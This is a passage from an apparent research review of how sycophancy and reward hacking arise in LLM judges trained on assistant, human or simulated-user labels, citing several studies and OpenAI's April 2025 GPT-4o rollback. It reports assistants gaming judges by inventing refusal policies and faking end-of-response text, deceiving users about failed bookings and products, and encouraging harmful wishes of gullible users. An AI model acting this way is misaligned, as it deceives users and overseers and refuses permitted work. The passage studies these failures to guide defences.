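An invalid score earned −1. The researchers then used the judges to train small assistants on other prompts and had gpt-oss-120b score the assistants' answers.

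Most assistants trained with score-only judges eventually got the highest possible reward from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to give answers that the judge scores highly but that are no better. Larger judges delayed it but did not prevent it. Giving the 14B judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised its agreement with that model from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect, but the assistants still learned to exploit the judge.

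The 8B reasoning judge had almost the same agreement, 89.3, yet assistants trained with it received steadily higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. But high scores did not always mean good answers. An assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained with the 4B reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, it invented a policy against writing such essays, inserted text marking the end of its response, and added a note that the refusal was correct. It used this strategy consistently in more than 100 answers that the researchers inspected.

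The strategy also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which chose this assistant's answers over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time in the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so this result does not show whether the strategy would have worked on a panel of judges from different model families.

This is a more serious problem for the case for assistant labels than a modest style bonus. The reasoning judges copied gpt-oss-120b well enough to pass on a weakness that gpt-oss-120b could not detect in its own evaluation. The study does not show that assistant labels are worse than the alternatives, because it did not train any judges on labels from people or simulated users. But a person who had asked for an essay would notice that there wasn't one, and a good user simulator might too. Real or simulated users could therefore help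 check a judge even if an assistant writes most of its labels.

### Flattery after the corrections

The corrections for self-preference were not designed to reduce sycophancy, and there is little reason to expect most of them to do so. For example, replacing two words with synonyms leaves the praise in a flattering answer intact. In the five-part comparison by Yang and colleagues, the flattering answer to the student could lose on accuracy and still win overall by seeming more relevant, clear and logical.

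A panel reduces only the preferences its members do not share. If A, B and C all gave agreeable answers a bonus of 0.4, those answers would win 59.9% of the labels against answers of equal quality, just as they would with a single labeller. Zhang and colleagues warn that UDA could reinforce a bias that most judges share. In the simplified model they use to justify it, UDA moves each judge's error towards the average error but leaves that average unchanged. Suppose three judges overrate a flattering model by 30, 40 and 50 points. If UDA removed three quarters of the differences between them, they would overrate it by 37.5, 40 and 42.5 points, so they would agree more closely but their average error would still be 40.

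The tests of these corrections measured self-preference, accuracy, or agreement with other judges and with people, but did not measure sycophancy separately. Researchers could measure it by running Fein and colleagues' test, which adds a wrong suggestion to the user's question, before and after each correction.

A written rule against flattery addresses the problem more directly, but it needs the same test. In the reasoning-judge study, the instructions for gpt-oss-120b already included a rule against answers designed to win high scores. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target the fake refusals specifically, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect them.

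## The case that user approval, real or simulated, rewards flattery

The argument against training on user approval is that people rate an answer on what they can see when they read it. They often like being agreed with, and they seldom see the harm bad advice will do later. A user simulator, unlike an evaluator with written rules, is meant to match users' preferences, so on this view a more accurate simulator reproduces both faults more closely and makes the judge trained on its feedback more sycophantic.

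### How approval and benefit come apart

Take the two answers to the student's essay again. Let v be the flattering answer's lead in qualities the student can see, such as clarity. Let a be the extra credit the student gives for agreement, and h the later cost of not having heard the correction. Then

log-odds that the student prefers the flattering answer = v + a

real benefit of the flattering answer over the candid one = v − h

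Because h does not appear in the first line, collecting more ratings would not reveal it.

Suppose the answers are equally clear, so v is 0. If seven students in ten prefer the flattering one, as before, a is about 0.85. A simulator with only half that value of a would choose the flattering answer 60% of the time, and a judge trained on its labels would learn a flattery bonus of 0.42. A perfect simulator would choose it 70% of the time, and the judge would learn the full bonus of 0.85.

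If a simulator rewards agreement more than real users do, making it more accurate would instead reduce the bonus for agreement. The argument therefore depends on whether people prefer agreement on average and whether simulators already exaggerate that preference.

The two faults also need different remedies. Telling users how things turned out could correct for h, but users who simply enjoy praise may still enjoy it.

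### Training an assistant on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what an assistant learns when its reward is the approval of users like these. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 openings for four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What raised the simulated user's rating | What the assistant learned to do |
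|---|---|---|
| Therapy chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking help, with a booking tool that always failed | No mention of the error | Claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | A good experience after taking the step | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's ideology | Endorse even extreme views |

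The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct as the assistant and used another copy of it to supply the user's ratings. In the conversations about risky steps, they found the copy's ratings unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini instead. The rater received a description of the user and predicted the score from 1 to 10 that this user would give. The researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the rater gave to each.

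The researchers also told the rater what the user wanted. In one therapy scenario, the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", and in the booking prompt, they wrote that the user doesn't like errors. The study therefore tests what training does once approval depends on flattery or concealment, not whether simulated users like flattery without being told to.

The researchers trained the assistant with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad and does not need pairs of answers. In each round, the current assistant held a new batch of conversations. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the assistant on both groups. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

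The assistant's behaviour was almost entirely safe at first, apart from some of its advice on risky steps and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. One trained assistant told a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem that stealing medication to sell was only borrowing, and advised her on how to hide it. Letting a trained assistant reason in a private scratchpad before replying almost never helped, because the assistant usually argued there that the harmful advice was good for the user.

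Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also behaved worse after this training. All of these models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how readily a current assistant would give such advice. But the incentive comes from the feedback, so it would also apply to a newer model trained this way.

### When only a few users reward harm

Most people who ask a therapist for help with gambling presumably don't want encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore split the users in the therapy chats into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded support for their harmful wish, while the others rewarded advice against it. The assistant could read a short profile of each user that described the gameable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

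Even when only 2% of users gave feedback that could be gamed, the assistant learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The problem would barely have shown in an average over all users.

The profiles made the gameable users easy to identify, so the researchers tried other clues. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the assistant learned to target them faster than before. The word "gullible" may have made it act more cautiously in the earlier test. When the openings were identical and the assistant had to tell users apart during the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. Half the users in these follow-up tests were gameable, which makes the pattern much easier to learn than if only 2% were.

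### Remedies that partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy chats, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini as an outside evaluator to remove harmful conversations from the training data, regardless of the simulated user's feedback. They tried a plain question about harm, a long list of principles, a five-point scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

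In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about their plans. The filter's input included the failed tool call, and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception, yet many of these conversations passed. GPT-4o-mini did recognize the behaviour when given a separate prompt specifically about it, which the researchers used to measure it. The filter's general question about harm may therefore have been part of the problem, and a specific criterion might have caught more of these conversations.

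Standard tests also missed much of the damage. Training on user approval often left the assistant's scores on two sycophancy benchmarks unchanged. Adding safety data made the assistants score better on such tests but did not make the therapy chats safer. One benchmark adds the user's suggestion to a quiz question, much as Fein and colleagues did when they tested reward models. A judge could pass such a test and still reward flattery in the kinds of conversation that supplied its labels.

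Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting. They consider it plausible for certain minorities of users, and argue from the 2% result that a minority is enough for the behaviour to emerge. They also describe parts of the set-up as unrealistic, including the booking tool that always fails and the risky steps that always turn out well. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it does. They ran no experiment with real users, which would have been expensive and, in some of these settings, possibly unethical.

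### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A case with real users followed a few months later. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

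OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

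In the student example, with β set to 1, the outside evaluator's labels cut the odds of the flattering answer to 25% of their original value. If a developer instead gives three quarters of the weight to that evaluator's reward and one quarter to the simulated students' approval, the odds fall only to about 44%. The combined reward still favours the correction, but flattery is markedly more common than it would be without the users' ratings. Approval would need more than about 62% of the weight before the reward favoured flattery.

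User approval misled OpenAI a second time when it tested the update. A small number of users tried the update before release and seemed to like it. The automated evaluations generally looked good too, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

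This is the best-known real case of the problem, but it is not a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company still considers this data useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The episode is consistent with the argument against user approval, but it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data.

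### Asking for feedback after the outcome

If the problem is that users rate too early, a developer can ask for their ratings later. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes dangerous, but a simulated user can be shown a simulated outcome immediately. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *RLHS* as reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

The main example is an online shop. A simulated customer who needs an 8K television asks a chatbot about three options. The chatbot can see the full specifications, but the customer can't. The customer then buys a television or leaves. In ordinary training, the customer rates the service at this point. In training with hindsight, the customer rates it only after a world model, which predicts what happens next, supplies the outcome, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution.

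The two ratings estimate different things:

value in foresight = average utility over the states of the world that the customer believes in

value in hindsight = average utility over the states of the world that the world model predicts

Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution, but the chatbot claims that one does and the customer is 90% sure it does. If a suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the value in foresight is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the value in hindsight is −1. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing what the customer believes, but lying can't raise the hindsight value because the world model doesn't take the conversation as input.

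Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and served as the world model. For each task, it compared pairs of conversations from two shops and chose the better service. These choices gave 10,000 training preferences. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the purchase failed to meet the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

With immediate feedback, a chatbot based on Llama 2 7B reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility was −0.71, so they would have been better off buying nothing. With hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and the utility 0.18. Hindsight still helped, with a utility of 0.12, when the world model was the much weaker Llama 2 7B itself.

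Unlike the raters in the manipulation study, these customers had no instructions to like flattery. Their instructions for scoring the service reserved the lowest score for misleading or incorrect information. They gave high scores to false claims because they could not tell that the claims were false, so they rewarded deception even without a preference for agreement.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online for a similar shopping task. Each participant received a product requirement, questioned a chatbot based on Llama 3 8B, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

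| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is strong evidence against training on immediate approval. Real people rated the two chatbots almost equally until they saw the outcome, although one had served them much worse. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating did not correlate significantly with true utility. But this was a five-minute task with an assigned requirement and a product whose fault was easy to state. Advice about a career or a relationship rarely has such a clear outcome.

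The researchers also compared the simulated customer with people in ten other scenarios, with 30 participants in each. It chose the same shop as the majority every time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, since a simulator that agreed with the majority 80% of the time would match all ten about one time in nine.

### What hindsight leaves out

A customer who learns only about the product they bought can still be misled about the others. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight claimed that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model and had no reason to complain, because it met the requirement. Giving the customer full information about every option would expose the false claim.

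Timing matters as well. In the manipulation study's conversations about risky steps, the simulated user sometimes reported back after going ahead, and reported a good experience. That was feedback after an outcome, and it still rewarded harmful advice, because the outcome came too soon to include the harm. Liang and colleagues give a bound that shows how long a user would have to wait. If people discount the future by a factor γ per day, the share of the largest possible difference in utility that remains unseen after N days is at most

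γ^(N+1)

With γ = 0.99, up to 73% could still be unseen after a month, but only about 2.5% after a year.

To simulate what happens to the student's essay, the world model needs the information that the ten per cent claim is false and that a teacher would probably object. That information would come from an assistant model, or at least from something with similar knowledge. Using hindsight therefore brings back a source of bias that user simulators were meant to avoid, although the assistant only predicts events and the user still gives the rating.

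Some flattery never leads to a bad outcome that the user would notice. Someone constantly praised for their political views or private poems may be just as pleased a year later. One benchmark measures how far a model changes its answers to suit the user's preferences, with lower scores being better. On it, the Llama 3 8B chatbot scored 68.5% before training, 70.0% after training on immediate feedback and 66.7% after training with hindsight. Training with hindsight reduced false claims about products much more clearly than it reduced this kind of sycophancy.

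### From assistants to judges

Most of this evidence concerns assistants trained on approval, but a developer choosing labels for a judge needs to know which responses the judge will rate highly. Williams and colleagues did not train a judge. They used a prompted judge as their rater, and it rated flattery highly because they had instructed it to.

The shopping study comes closer because some of its runs used a judge trained on simulated-user feedback. In those runs, including the one that ended with a utility of −0.71, Liang and colleagues trained a reward model on the simulated customers' choices, then used its scores to train the chatbot. They did not test which answers this judge preferred, but the chatbot's false claims make it very likely that the judge rewarded such claims. When they trained on immediate feedback with DPO, which needs no separate judge, the utility was −0.51. The judge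 may have lowered the utility further, or the chatbot may have had more chances to exploit it, since the chatbot kept writing new answers during training, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set.

Unlike a judge trained once on fixed pairs, an assistant in repeated training can discover tactics that nobody put into the data, such as talking users out of a booking. Mild flattery in the fixed pairs would teach the judge to reward mild flattery. More extreme behaviour becomes a risk when a developer uses the judge's scores to train a new assistant, because that assistant will search for tactics that raise its score.

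The comparison with assistant-written labels is also incomplete. An outside evaluator with the product specifications could have caught the false claim about the television without a simulated outcome. Neither study trained a judge on such labels, so neither measures how much worse user approval is.

The result about the 2% applies more to judges that can tell users apart. Suppose 98% of users choose a flattering answer one time in five, and the other 2% choose it nine times in ten. A judge that can't tell the users apart learns from the average, 21.4%, and scores the flattering answer 1.30 points below the candid one. The gap would be 1.39 without the 2%, so they have almost no influence. A judge that reads each user's profile can learn both patterns, and for the 2% it would score the flattering answer 2.20 points higher than the candid one. Personalization, one of the benefits that Naous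 and colleagues hoped for, would therefore remove the protection that averaging gives. OpenAI reported a possible sign of this in ChatGPT, where memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

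## Where a judge's preference for agreement comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people like answers that agree with them, so models trained on their preferences learn to agree. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update fits this. But in three large collections of human preferences, the preferred answers are only slightly more agreeable than the others on average, and three families of open models were already sycophantic before preference training. A judge may therefore also get a preference for agreement from its rubric or the model it starts from, so finding different labellers may not be enough to make it less sycophantic.

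### How labels could teach a judge to reward agreement

The early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). It found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the 2023 experiments, optimizing Anthropic's Claude 2 more strongly against a preference model also increased some forms of sycophancy.

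Shapira and colleagues work out when training on a judge's scores makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and they divide the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Let p be the probability that the model endorses the belief before training. Let M₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the endorsing answers and M₀ the average over the correcting ones, where r is the judge's score and β again sets how strongly the reward affects the result. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of endorsement by

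change = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / (pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀)

The denominator is always positive, so the model becomes more sycophantic exactly when M₁ is greater than M₀. When β is small, this means that answers that endorse the false belief score higher on average than answers that don't. When p is close to zero, the change is too, because the model almost never endorses false beliefs and a biased reward has little to amplify.

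When β is larger, a judge that prefers corrections on average can still make an assistant more sycophantic, because a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose that p is 0.5 and that every correcting answer scores 1. One endorsing answer in ten scores 4 and the rest score 0, so endorsing answers average 0.4. With β = 0.1, training lowers the probability of endorsement to 49%. With β = 1, training raises it to 70%, because the few answers that score 4 become far more likely.

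The judge's scores depend in turn on how people label pairs that contain one endorsing and one correcting answer. For each such pair, let P be the share of labellers who choose the endorsing answer. The labellers' bias is then

B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels, the average score gap between endorsing and correcting answers has the same sign as B. Endorsing answers can win most of the labels even when B is negative. Suppose labellers choose the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but 1% of the time in the tenth. Endorsing answers then win 54% of the labels, but B is −0.09, so the judge would score corrections higher on average.

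To find out how often real judges favour endorsement, the researchers took factual questions from sets such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and either added a wrong suggestion from the user or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. Endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, which the researchers call positive reward tilt. This share may include questions that a reward model would have got wrong without any suggestion. Fein and colleagues excluded such questions from their similar test.

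Reward tilt also predicted whether selecting answers by score would increase or reduce sycophancy. As N grew, best-of-N sampling produced more sycophantic answers on prompts with positive tilt and fewer on prompts with negative tilt. This is good evidence that a judge's scores can make an assistant more or less sycophantic, but it doesn't show whether human labels caused the tilt in these reward models.

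The theory also suggests a correction. A developer could subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model least is

λ = (1/β) × log(M₁ / M₀)

whenever M₁ is the larger of the two. In the example with β = 1, λ is about 0.85. The developer would need a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement with it, which is difficult when the user only hints at the belief or the answer endorses it through selective framing. Shapira and colleagues did not test this correction in training.

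### How much agreement human preference data rewards

Agreement is often appropriate, so a preference for agreeable answers does not by itself show that people reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, mostly at Meta, so recorded both how far each answer agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim deserved agreement. Their grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, rated answers on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly validating it, and sorted the claims into categories such as valid, invalid and contested. In tests of the grading method, its judgments of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched people's judgments about 92% of the time.

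The researchers applied this method to three collections of human preferences: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. They kept only conversations in which the user made at least one claim. Their main measure is

agreement margin = P(preferred answer is more agreeable) − P(preferred answer is less agreeable)

| Dataset | Agreement margin | Preferred answer more agreeable | Less agreeable | Equal | Pairs |
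|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

All three margins are positive, but ties are the most common result. When the two answers differed in agreeableness, people preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. A Bradley-Terry judge whose only input was which answer was more agreeable would learn a bonus of about 0.36 for that answer from either of the first two datasets and 0.10 from the third. It would learn a bonus of 0.85 from the students, seven in ten of whom preferred praise for their essay.

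These figures do not isolate a preference for agreement, because the more agreeable answer may also have been clearer or more accurate. The margin also varies with the type of claim.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
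| Unsupported, about the user's own character or abilities | too few pairs | too few pairs | −7.7% |

People's preference for answers that agree with valid factual claims is harmless, because the user was right. The result for invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena is more worrying. If 51.8% of the answer pairs for these claims were ties, as in Chatbot Arena overall, people would have preferred the more agreeable answer in about 74% of the rest, slightly more often than the students did.

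A stricter comparison counts only pairs in which one answer agreed inappropriately and the other did not. People preferred the inappropriately agreeing answer slightly more often than the other, by 2.0 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, 2.3 in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They also tended to reject answers that wrongly challenged a valid claim, by 4.1, 2.5 and 0.7 points respectively. In Chatbot Arena, this tendency was stronger than the preference for unwarranted agreement.

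A judge could learn to prefer agreement even from sensible labels. If many users in the training data are right, the labels will usually favour answers that agree with them, and a judge that can't tell valid from invalid claims may learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking the balance of valid and invalid claims before training and giving more weight to cases that call for correction. They did not train a judge on any of these datasets, so the size of this effect is unknown.

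The margins remained positive in all three datasets with either Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, at 7% to 10% for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 1.5% to 3.4% for Community Alignment. But any two graders agreed only 54% to 61% of the time on which answer was more agreeable or whether they were equally agreeable, so the figures for small groups of claims are less certain than the overall result.

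### The role of the annotator

The people who labelled the three datasets had different roles. HH-RLHF used crowdworkers, who chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena's voters were real users comparing answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment recruited annotators for a study of how values differ between people, which may have made them think more explicitly about values when judging an answer.

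Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that labels from the people who wrote the prompts produce more sycophantic judges than labels from other people. They reason that a labeller may choose an agreeable answer because it seems supportive or because the labeller shares the user's mistaken belief. The second cause should be strongest when the labeller also wrote the prompt.

The figures for invalid moral and interpersonal claims fit the conjecture. The margin was 23.4% among Chatbot Arena's real users, 3.4% among crowdworkers in a user's role, and −2.3% in Community Alignment. If role explains the difference, people asked to imagine being the user do not fully reproduce the reactions of a user who holds the belief. A simulated-user judge that reproduced those reactions better would then also reward agreement more.

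However, besides role, the datasets differ in their questions, answers and kinds of users. Moral or interpersonal content appears in 30.2% of the Community Alignment examples, compared with 12.6% of those from HH-RLHF. Users who seem closed to disagreement are most common in Chatbot Arena. The two answers in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different models, whereas annotators for Community Alignment chose from four answers, which the researchers split into pairs. The high rate of ties in Community Alignment suggests that those answers often differed little in agreeableness, which would make a preference for agreement harder to detect.

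Language does not seem to explain Community Alignment's small margin, which was only 0.7% in the part assigned to English. But the dataset's US annotators did not reliably resist flattery. They preferred the more agreeable answer by a margin of 10.1% when users made invalid factual claims (375 comparisons), and the less agreeable answer by 14.2% when users made contested claims about themselves (267 comparisons).

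An experiment could test the effect of role directly by showing three groups the same prompts and answers. The people who wrote the prompts would label the answers from their own point of view, a second group would label them while imagining being those users, and a third would label them as outsiders. Differences between the groups' labels could then not be due to differences in the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison is a good reason to run such an experiment, though it can't take its place.

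### Rubrics that reward agreement

An assistant model's instructions may also lead it to reward agreement, even if the developer didn't intend this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with rubrics for 20 values, including empathy, courtesy and social harmony. They chose these values because an earlier screening suggested that a judge that stressed them would favour sycophantic answers. The screening began with 3,602 values and groups of values from a catalogue based on 308,210 real conversations with AI systems.

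Claude Opus wrote rubrics for the chosen values. Its instructions did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics openly rewarded it. The supportiveness rubric favoured answers that validate the user's views, and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had an opposing rubric that prioritised accuracy, criticism or a willingness to disagree.

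The researchers used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the judge and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with each rubric. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, here eight, and learns from how their rewards compare:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Because calculating the advantage involves dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, even a slight preference can have a large effect. If seven answers score 4 out of 5 and one flattering answer scores 5, the flattering answer's advantage is about 2.6. Its advantage would be the same if the other seven had scored 1.

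After 1,000 training steps, the researchers tested each model on 3,328 messages in which a user made a claim that did not warrant simple agreement. On average, models trained with the value-stressing rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for those trained with the opposing rubrics, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The rate was higher with the value-stressing rubrics for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

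The differences were small but still growing when training ended. The average difference was 0.34 points after ten steps, 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500. Longer training might have increased it further, although the experiment used only one small model and one training method.

A model trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately in 37.89% of cases. Rubrics that explicitly favoured correction reduced that rate by only about one point, while the rubrics that stressed the values raised it by two. This result suggests that a rule against flattery, one of the main attractions of assistant-written labels, may not by itself remove much sycophancy from a model that already has it.

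The first 20 values were not typical. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, stressing some of them increased inappropriate agreement and stressing others reduced it. Agreement rose with the context-awareness rubric, which rewards answers that fit the user's apparent worldview, and fell with the clinical precision rubric, which penalizes reassuring generalities. The experiment shows that a kind-sounding rubric can accidentally make a model more sycophantic, but not how often developers' rubrics do so.

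### Sycophancy before preference training

If preference labels were the main cause of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic during preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this in three families of open models whose developers had released versions from several stages of training. The main stages were pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (learning to imitate example answers), and preference training. Two of the families then had reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

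The researchers used three tests. SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct answer to a maths or medical question after the user objects. A test from Perez and colleagues' 2022 paper measures how often a model agrees with the opinion of a user who has described their background and beliefs. A model that ignored those beliefs would agree about half the time. ELEPHANT uses requests for personal advice to measure social sycophancy, such as validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a questionable premise. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

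| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
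| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Before preference training, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after that training, and at least 85% of its final score. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On ELEPHANT, supervised fine-tuning had already added 27 to 35 points.

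The 92% figure slightly understates the effect of preference training on the opinion test, because a neutral score there is 50%, not zero. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above neutral before preference training and 42.0 points above it afterwards, so the earlier stages still account for 83% of the excess. OLMo 3's largest rise on this test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

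The mixed results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory that preference training can raise or lower sycophancy, depending on the reward. In their experiment, a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. Neither study supports the claim that preference training always increases sycophancy.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished agreeing with a user from disagreeing, and showed that strengthening it could make the models more sycophantic, though the effect was weak in OLMo 3. On average, fine-tuning examples and preference data produced this pattern with broadly similar strength, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. In all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference data showed the pattern more strongly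 than the rejected ones, so the preference data still favoured agreement to some extent.

Human preferences may also have influenced the models earlier, through the fine-tuning data. More advanced assistants wrote much of that data, and those assistants had gone through preference training. An open model could therefore learn sycophancy by imitating assistants that had learned it from human approval. The models were also small, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

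The three tests measure different things, so their scores are not interchangeable. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies and finds that none measured whether people perceived the models' behaviour as sycophantic. Without such evidence, it recommends a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias". Agreeing with a user's political opinion, for example, could be flattery or an attempt at personalization.

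None of these tests involved judge models, but the results probably matter for judges too, because developers often build a judge from an assistant that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. Such a judge may start with a preference for agreement, whoever writes its labels, and Christian and colleagues' experiments suggest that inherited preferences can survive a great deal of further training. The link to judges is still an inference, because a model that writes agreeable answers will not necessarily score them highly.

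Base models, like the one UserLM-8b started from, also tend to agree with users. Those in the table agreed with users' opinions about 72% of the time. Their high SycEval scores are harder to interpret, because base models have not been trained to hold a conversation and may change their answers because they fail to follow it.

The choice of assistant probably matters a great deal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 assistants and found rates of inappropriate agreement between 0.18% and 47.88%. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user right before the question raised the rate in every model, by 6.97 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. Personalized judges and prompted user simulators also receive such profiles, so they might become more agreeable too, but the researchers tested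 only assistants' answers.

### Judges that change their verdict when challenged

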